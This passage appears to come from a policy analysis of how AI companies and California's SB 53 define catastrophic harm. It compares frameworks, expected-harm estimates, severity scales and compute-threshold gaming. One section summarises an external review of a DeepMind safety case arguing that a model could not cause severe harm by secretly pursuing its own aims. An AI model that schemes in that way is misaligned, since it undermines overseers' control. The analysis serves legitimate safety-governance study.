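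OpenAI does not use the casualty figure beyond the threat model. It does not specify how many people a "known threat" must be able to kill, so the term might cover a chemical that could kill 30 people or one that could kill 3,000. Raman and colleagues note that tests of ability can implicitly reflect a company's tolerance for risk. But an outsider can't work out from OpenAI's threshold what chance of mass death the company accepts from a model just below it.

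OpenAI applied a capability threshold to Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the company's systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Neither account mentions a change to the figure of thousands of people.

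A company can also promise to prevent catastrophes without setting a capability threshold for one of their main causes. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided in 2025 and dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. The result therefore triggered no requirement in the policy, although Anthropic could still take precautions.

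The research organisation GovAI reviewed version 3.0 as a whole in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred companies to be honest about their constraints than to make commitments they won't follow. It also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI's second framework, for SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two severity cutoffs, and it acknowledges that the older framework may define catastrophic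 risk differently.

Like California's floor analyses, the new definition mentions deaths but not serious injuries. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figures only as examples and says the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

Lowering the severity cutoff from thousands of people to 50 barely changed the capability thresholds. The new framework sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the old High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers follow the old wording nearly as closely.

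The old thresholds may already have been strict enough for attacks by novices. A novice with a known chemical weapon might kill 51 people or 5,000, so a threshold based on the novice's ability would serve both cutoffs. But a model below that threshold might still contribute to a smaller disaster. Tier 1, the lowest tier, includes models that give experts "minor uplift", and a chemist who needed only a little help might use such a model to poison 60 people. If the help was material, that risk would meet California's definition.

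European law probably had a clearer effect on the new framework. The EU's Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the framework covers it, including election interference. This partly restores a subject that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers for manipulation, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

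Having two documents may also affect enforcement. California can fine a large developer for violating the framework it publishes under SB 53, and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. The newer document's tier tables describe dangerous abilities but do not repeat the older framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level. If OpenAI kept developing a model at that level, it could argue that it had not violated the framework the state enforces.

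### Severity without probability

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies, including these four, on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

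Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying each other.

All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as both severity and probability. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's figure of thousands of people gives only the severity. If two companies both define severe harm as 2,000 deaths, but one accepts a yearly chance of one in a million and the other accepts one in a hundred, the expected harm is 0.002 deaths a year at the first and 20 at the second.

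Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance also makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. Outsiders can see a company raise its limit from one in a million to one in a thousand, but they may not notice if it reinterprets the word "acceptable".

The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. They also acknowledge that AI developers lack the decades of accident records that aviation and nuclear power can use to estimate probabilities. OpenAI's later framework for SB 53 still states no maximum probability in its account of acceptable risk. The company writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment".

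### Testing a safety claim that has no definition

The lack of a number caused a practical problem for the outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company claimed that a model would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one.

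Six reviewers, from organisations including SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They read it independently, looked for gaps in the logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and searched for counterexamples. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they could not tell what the company was claiming. They defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

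That choice affected what they found. The reviewers argued that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, and gave two examples from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

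The CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' $1 billion cutoff, so it is a good counterexample under their definition. On the UK estimate alone, it would be far below OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' cutoff, so it doesn't count as severe harm even under their definition. It still shows that one bad change can do great damage under normal supervision, but DeepMind could fairly reply that its claim was about something larger.

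| Text | People | Money | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | A "meaningful" increase in risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, as an example | $1 billion in property damage or losses, as an example | "Foreseeable and material" |
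| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold, April 2026 | "Catastrophic damages", no figure | No figure | "Serious potential" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale", no figure | No figure | Part of expected harm, no figure |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Above $1 billion | No figure |

### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

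Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' thresholds on a common scale by estimating expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences. An AI model can therefore raise expected harm by increasing the number of attacks, their chance of success, or the damage from each success.

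For cyberattacks, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to that cost if it were available through a public interface.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
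|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7.2 million |
| All ten types | | | | $67.9 billion |

The researchers then compare the total, $67.9 billion, with the $1 billion in SB 53. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous use of the model to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, or to about 0.7 percent to get below the $500 million in SB 1047. The researchers estimate that releasing the model's weights to the public would add about $136 billion of harm a year, a public service with safety filters about $39 billion, and access limited to vetted users about $0.3 billion.

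As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons set a year of attacks around the world against SB 53's cutoff of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Only two of the ten types of attack average more than $1 billion per attack. If every attack does the average damage for its type, AI would add one such incident about every 380 years, based on the researchers' own inputs, with an expected cost of roughly $10 million a year. Some attacks would do more damage than average, so the true figure should be higher, but most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes that would never meet California's cutoff.

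A limit of $1 billion a year is also extremely strict, because it allows global cybercrime to rise by only 0.2 percent. The researchers calculate that a model which never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, mainly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Many ordinary chatbots would therefore exceed the limit, so it does little to identify the most dangerous models.

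The inputs are also uncertain. The researchers chose most of the values themselves, including the effects of restricting access, and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If better defences removed three quarters of the added harm from lower-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method and make strong claims only about public access, where the total exceeds $1 billion even if global cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

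Under the researchers' proposed minimum threshold for companies, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step simulated attack at a reliably non-zero rate, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. The threshold is based on capability rather than the dollar calculation, so an outside tester can check it without knowing what cybercrime costs. The work on expected harm helps explain why the capability matters.

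### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from biological attacks in casualties and compare it with California's threshold of 50 people. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, releasing it, and avoiding detection. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

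An attack's overall chance of success can be no higher than the chance of completing its least likely stage. Suppose AI raises a group's chance of producing a workable plan from 50 to 100 percent, but only one group in 1,000 could complete the laboratory work and release the pathogen. The overall chance rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. That is still small, but if a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected harm of each attempt has risen by 500 deaths, ten times California's figure.

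To turn this into a yearly figure, the researchers would need to know how many groups try each year. For cybercrime, they can check their estimates against records of real attacks. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts can estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the typical death toll, but they don't have enough records to check those estimates.

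Existing tests do not fill the gap, because models already do so well on planning questions that these tests no longer distinguish between them, and the later, physical stages lack widely accepted tests. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help with the whole process, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and outsiders can't repeat the trials.

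The researchers therefore set no minimum threshold for biology, but describe the evidence one would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and the threshold would apply if their combined estimate showed a large enough increase, perhaps a doubling, after allowing for uncertainty. The increase would have to come from help with obtaining, preparing or releasing the pathogen, where attackers face the greatest obstacles.

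Even that threshold would not match California's cutoff. An attack that killed 60 people could meet the statutory definition but fall below the threshold. The researchers focus on mass-casualty attacks because the companies wrote their thresholds with such attacks in mind.

The method they follow comes from SaferAI, which also scored the twelve frameworks and had staff on the DeepMind review. The three studies are therefore not independent arguments for putting numbers on risk. Their findings are easier to check, since anyone can look for a definition of "severe" in a company's documents.

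### Measuring the speed of AI progress instead

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, because nobody has seen such automation or its effects. The companies' thresholds instead measure the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires twice the normal rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic (2026) clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

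If "several months" means three, both thresholds put the company 12 months ahead of where it would have been. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the rate produces 24. The researchers propose the first threshold as a common minimum, measured with an index that combines many tests of AI ability. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier rate in the four and a half months before Mythos Preview, which put the company about seven months ahead.

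## How the numbers compare with other measures of catastrophe

An attack that kills 51 people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but as a "moderate" event on the scale the British government uses for national emergencies. Definitions of global catastrophe start at millions of deaths. The legal thresholds are closer to the harm caused by a plane crash or one of the smaller storms in a bad hurricane season.

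### 50 people and $1 billion on three severity scales

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), the public version of a classified assessment, scores the impact of each risk from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Its sample bands for deaths are 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, and over 1,000. The bands for economic cost range from millions of pounds at level 1 to tens of billions at level 5. The *UK National Risk Register 2025* kept the same bands.

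At $1.30 to the pound, $1 billion is about £770 million, which is also level 3, "moderate". Injuries are scored in separate bands, where 51 casualties with no deaths would reach only level 2, "limited". The government combines scores for seven kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services, so an attack that killed 51 people could rank higher if it also cut off a city's water.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose six levels for harm from AI. "Tragic" harm starts at 20 deaths or $200 million, "severe" at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and "globally catastrophic" at 500 million deaths. They derive the boundaries by multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and then rounding:

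- 21 ≈ 20
- 21 × 34 = 714 ≈ 700
- 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270 ≈ 40,000

Two more steps give 3.5 million and 500 million. The researchers say this rapid growth reflects how AI's effects can cascade through society, and that they chose the starting point to produce practical levels. The second reason is more convincing, because nothing about AI makes 34 or 55 the right multiple. But anyone can see how they got 700, while California's record doesn't show how the state arrived at 50.

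One of the paper's dollar figures looks like a misprint. The first three levels work out at $10 million per death, but the fourth, "devastating", pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. A boundary of $400 billion would fit much better, because the paper lists Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, under the level below.

The third scale comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and can then revise their own ratings. The survey classed harm as "substantial" at 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" at up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

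| Harm | UK register (5 levels) | Wisakanto and colleagues (6 levels) | Saeri and colleagues (5 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | 3, moderate | 2, tragic | 3, substantial |
| 51 serious injuries, no deaths | 2, limited | No figure for injuries | 2, minor |
| 100 deaths | 3, moderate | 2, tragic | 4, severe |
| $500 million | 3, moderate | 2, tragic | 4, severe |
| Just over $1 billion | 3, moderate | 2, tragic | 4, severe |
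| 2,000 deaths | 5, catastrophic | 3, severe | 4, severe |
| $200 billion | 5, catastrophic | 4, devastating, as printed | 5, catastrophic |

The last two rows show the lowest amounts that meet OpenAI's older definition of severe harm. None of the three scales puts California's figures at its top level. The injury row shows the widest disagreement, since 51 serious injuries count as a catastrophe under California's definition but as "minor" harm in the expert survey.

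The legal figures have also begun to influence technical definitions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that the reviewers looked for existing definitions of "severe harm" and found two, one in New York's RAISE Act and one from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which puts severe harm at 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds. The reviewers' own figures therefore don't independently support New York's.

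### Past events near the lines

The table below compares eight past events with the cutoffs by size alone. It does not account for whether AI was involved or whether a court would accept the losses as property damage.

| Event | Harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella attack in Oregon, 1984 | 45 people in hospital, no deaths | No | No |
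| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 deaths, about 50 severe injuries | Yes | Depends which other injuries were serious |
| Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, 2009 | 50 deaths | No, by one person | No |
| Knight Capital trading error, 2012 | Over $460 million | No | No |
| Orlando nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 deaths, 53 people wounded | Yes | Only if nearly all the wounds were serious |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
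| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-air collision over Washington, January 2025 | 67 deaths | Yes | No |

The Washington collision falls between the old and new casualty figures. The Orlando shooting passes the lower one only because the laws count injuries.

A cutoff of 50 people is low compared with the toll of a pandemic, but neither of the two best-known biological attacks in modern American history would reach it if only deaths and hospitalizations counted. In Oregon, members of a religious group contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, 45 of whom needed hospital treatment. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others.

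The legal definitions make the two large computer failures harder to compare with the thresholds. NotPetya spread from a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Destroyed data probably counts as property, but part of that total was lost business. The CrowdStrike outage did less lasting damage to machines, so more of its cost came from cancelled flights and idle staff. A similar failure caused by an AI model could cost several billion dollars but cause less than $1 billion in property damage.

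According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the new edition adds a risk called "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the July 2024 outage. The risk has an impact score of 4 out of 5, which does not depend on how much of the cost a Californian court would count as property damage.

### Billion-dollar storms and insured catastrophes

A loss of $1 billion is not rare. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted 403 American weather and climate disasters between 1980 and 2024 that each cost at least that much after adjusting for inflation, including 27 in 2024. The agency stopped updating the list in May 2025, and the nonprofit Climate Central has since continued it.

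NOAA said it chose $1 billion because disasters above that line account for more than 80 percent of the damage from all recorded American weather disasters. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much damage the list leaves out. California's legislature could not have justified its own $1 billion threshold this way, because it had no long record of AI disasters to consult, but it could have said what kinds of accident it meant to exclude.

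Insurers use much lower figures. Property Claim Services, a company that tracks catastrophes for American insurers, counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least $25 million in insured property losses and affects many policyholders and insurers. The threshold is meant to let companies group thousands of claims under a single event. Property Claim Services has raised it twice since 1949, from $1 million to $5 million and then, in 1997, to $25 million.

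Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, includes an event in its yearly catastrophe statistics if at least 20 people die or go missing, 50 are injured, or 2,000 lose their homes. An event can also qualify on financial losses, and Swiss Re raises those thresholds each year with American inflation. California also uses a figure of 50, but Swiss Re counts injuries separately from deaths and does not require them to be serious.

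Federal terrorism insurance has one threshold for recognising an attack and another, 40 times higher, for spending public money. The Treasury can certify an attack as terrorism only if insured losses exceed $5 million, and the government starts sharing the cost only when the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. The recent federal AI bills use one pair of figures, 50 people and $1 billion, both to define the risks that developers must assess and to limit when the government can stop a model, although those purposes differ at least as much.

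### The implied price of a casualty

Cutting California's casualty figure from 100 people to 50 raised the implied value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million ($1 billion divided by 50). The US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, lies between the two.

The value of a statistical life adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, rather than pricing a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, and $1 billion to about 70 deaths.

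California's casualty and property cutoffs roughly match in dollar value only if every victim dies. The department values a serious injury at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.5 million. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would come to about $76 million on that scale, less than a tenth of the property cutoff. For such an attack, the casualty test is met at a much lower level of harm than the property test.

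The ratio will also change, because California's figures are fixed and the federal value of a statistical life is not. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* set that value at $9.1 million for 2012, based on empirical studies, and provided for it to rise with prices and real incomes. It has since grown by about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate it will reach $20 million, the value per death implied by California's figures, in about 2035.

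Other pairs of figures imply very different prices:

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lowest amounts | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, "tragic" | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, "globally catastrophic" | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
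| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

In the expert survey, the money test for catastrophe is much easier to meet than the casualty test. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, far below the threshold of a million deaths, but its cost of about $125 billion would make it catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The experts' estimates for "catastrophic" harm are therefore not simply estimates of the chance of a million deaths.

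Because the laws keep the two tests separate, they can cover a less harmful attack and miss a more harmful one. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $600 million of property does $1.17 billion of harm at the federal value, but it meets neither test. The attack with 51 serious injuries, which does $76 million of harm by the same method, meets the casualty test. A combined test would avoid this, but a court would have to value every injury before deciding whether the law applied.

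### How far the figures are from a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not amount to a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would. They did not set an exact cutoff between these figures, saying that they did not yet need one. Their upper figures are 200,000 times California's casualty figure and 10,000 times its dollar figure.

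The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines global catastrophic risk without numbers, covering events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, uses nearly the same words. Congress could leave the definition vague because the Act directs federal agencies to study and plan for such risks and does not fine companies for misjudging them.

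Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. They count people affected as well as people killed. One of their examples, the 1918 influenza pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people, at most about 6 percent of the world's population at the time.

Existential risk is a different category because it depends on whether humanity could recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent global tyranny, even if it killed nobody.

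DeepMind's researchers describe severe harm with two extreme examples. According to the safety-case review, they exclude a self-driving car crash, because fatal crashes are already common with ordinary cars, and include risks that would permanently destroy humanity. California's cutoff lies between these extremes, but so do nearly all the disasters in this comparison.

The Assembly committee's remark about "only the most dire situations" implies that its members considered 100 people a high threshold. The drafting record doesn't suggest that California's legislators intended the figure as an early warning, and it is far too low if they wanted to single out threats to civilisation.

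A low cutoff is sensible because the number of victims depends partly on luck. The Tokyo attackers carried impure sarin in plastic bags and punctured them with sharpened umbrellas. With purer sarin and a better way to spread it, they could have killed far more than 14 people. A rule that covered only attacks likely to kill thousands might exclude a model that helped a less competent group, even though the next group to get the same help might be more competent.

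Grey and Segerie point out that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and add better safeguards afterwards. If a law required evidence of harm on that scale, the evidence would come too late to use. After an accident that injures 60 people, there is still time to find the cause and change the rules.

The low thresholds make companies spend time on accidents that resemble those in other industries. They may also lead readers to confuse the legal term "catastrophic" with its everyday or scientific meaning. For example, when Saeri and colleagues report a greater than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" harm, they mean harm far larger than what SB 53 calls catastrophic.

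A law with a lower cutoff may also fail to cover some larger dangers. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove among the existential risks from AI, but SB 53 would not cover such a regime if it took power through surveillance and propaganda alone.

### The missing probability

The British register gives each risk a likelihood as well as a severity. Its five likelihood bands run from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, measured over two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The 2026 guide puts a pandemic at level 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on water infrastructure has the same likelihood but only a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds. If the two are about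 equally likely, the pandemic deserves more preparation because its impact would be greater.

Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. A "tragic" harm of at least 20 deaths gets a 5 if its likelihood is at least one in ten. An "extreme" harm of at least 3.5 million deaths also gets a 5 if its likelihood is one in a million. At these minimum values, the expected number of deaths is 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The event that SB 53 describes, with just over 50 deaths, could get any level from 0 to 5 depending on its likelihood.

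SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves a developer to decide what chance of harm is too small to matter, what period to measure it over, and whether to count its models separately or together.

These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose companies treat a yearly catastrophe risk below 1 percent per model as immaterial, and 50 models each carry a risk just below that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50), even though each company could truthfully report that its own model posed no material risk.

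*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also uses a threshold of 50 people, but combines it with a probability. It proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant. Fifty plants, each at the limit, would together have about a 1 percent chance of such an accident each year.

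There is no sign that California took its figure from this British rule, which, unlike California's, counts only deaths. But the British rule is a complete criterion because it specifies the number of victims, the frequency and the activity. An engineer who estimates a risk of one in 2,000 a year therefore knows that the plant fails the criterion.

An AI developer has far fewer accident records to draw on, but it could still give a range of probabilities and explain it. If its estimates ran from one in 100 to one in a million, regulators would at least know how uncertain the developer was, which they cannot learn from the word "material".

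The expert survey suggests that this word could matter more than the casualty figure. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn that such averages express belief and are not calibrated forecasts. Some of the harms the experts had in mind, such as the collapse of democracy, might not meet California's definition.

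A single attack that killed a million people would exceed California's cutoff of 50 people, and would still exceed it if the cutoff were raised to 100 or even 10,000. If the chance of such an attack is only a tenth of the experts' figure, it is about 2 percent over five years. A company that read "material" to mean more than 5 percent would therefore exclude this risk.

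## Evidence of gaming near numeric cutoffs

A developer that knows a threshold before training starts can plan a run that stays below it. No AI developer is known to have said publicly that it did this. Outside estimates show no obvious cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but they are too rough to show whether any developers have done it. In the clearest case of a company fitting a product under an AI-related limit, Nvidia redesigned its best chips in 2022 and 2023 so that it could keep selling them to China.

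### Gaming and ordinary efficiency

Gaming means changing a product, a company or a report to land on the favourable side of a cutoff without reducing the danger that the cutoff stands for. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It is gaming California's law, which starts at 10^26, if it stops at 9.9 × 10^25 to stay below the cutoff and makes up the lost ability by a method that the law does not count. If it stops there because further training no longer improves the model, that is ordinary efficiency, though an outsider would see the same total in both cases.

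Some responses to a threshold serve the rule's purpose. A developer might remove data on dangerous viruses from the training set to keep its model below a capability threshold for biological weapons. The developer would be reacting to the threshold, but the model would also be safer.

Whether a developer gamed a threshold depends on what it would have done without the rule, which only the developer knows for certain. Training compute appeals to regulators partly because it is easy to check, but this also makes it easy to plan around. The EU's enforcement body, the AI Office, called compute an imperfect proxy for ability in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), but wanted a criterion that companies could easily check. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) repeats another scholar's warning that a compute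 threshold rewards developers for designing models to fall under it without making them less dangerous.

### How the bunching test works

Economists look for gaming by counting cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a rule burdens companies above the cutoff, and some companies respond by staying under it, there should be more cases than expected just below it and fewer just above it. Economists call the excess below the cutoff "bunching".

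The first step is to estimate how many cases would lie near the line without the rule. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the counts further away on both sides, then extend the curve across the stretch they left out. They subtract this expected count from the observed one and divide by the expected density, which is the number of cases normally found in one unit of size:

bunching = (observed count − expected count) / expected density

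Suppose a law imposes new duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and the curve predicts 100 firms at each size near that cutoff. It then predicts 500 firms with 45 to 49 employees. If researchers count 800, there are 300 extra firms, as many as the curve predicts for three sizes. The law has therefore probably held back firms that would otherwise have had 50, 51 or 52 employees. A gap at those sizes would support this reading.

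Cases can also cluster at a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law, such as people's preference for round numbers. Researchers therefore check whether similar clusters appear at 40 or 60 employees, where nothing changes legally, and compare the counts with those from before the law existed.

The test needs many cases and accurate measurements, and neither is available for AI models. Suppose a curve predicts three models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and researchers find five. If models appear independently, five or more would turn up about 18 percent of the time even if nobody was gaming the threshold.

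Developers also often keep their compute secret. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler noted that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported total above 10^25. A legal threshold may make developers more secretive, because a published total is now also evidence about which rules apply to them. The European Commission is better placed than outsiders to run the test, since developers have to notify it of models above 10^25, but those notifications would not cover models just below that threshold.

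### Estimates near 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list appears to stop around the middle of 2025. For eight of the 33, Epoch gives no numerical estimate and judges only that they probably reached the threshold. Another 22 models probably fell below it, but Epoch cannot confidently rule them out.

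Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. The table shows how Epoch arrived at some of the figures near the two thresholds.

| Model | Estimated operations | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer reported it |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Calculated at 8.4 × 10^24, then raised because the model outperformed Inflection-2 |
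| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and the price of rented chips |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Number of parameters and amount of data |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | A low-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | A high-precision estimate |

A company trying to avoid the European threshold would aim for 9 × 10^24 rather than 1.1 × 10^25, so the six models are mild evidence against gaming. But the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025, after the period the list covers, so the developers had less reason to stay below the threshold. The list also leaves out numerical estimates for models below 10^25, and a test for bunching needs estimates on both sides of the threshold.

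One model that Epoch mentions looks more suspicious. Meta reported training compute slightly under 10^25 FLOP for Movie Gen, which generates video. But a single total near a cutoff isn't evidence of motive, because some model will eventually land there by chance.

Gaming the American threshold would produce a cluster of models just below it, but Epoch has no estimates between GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4's 1.5 × 10^26. However, the estimated range for Opus 4 spans the threshold, and the eight models without estimates could be anywhere above 10^25.

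The measurement error is larger than the effect researchers would be looking for. When a developer reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could easily be estimated at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. One of the test cases, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

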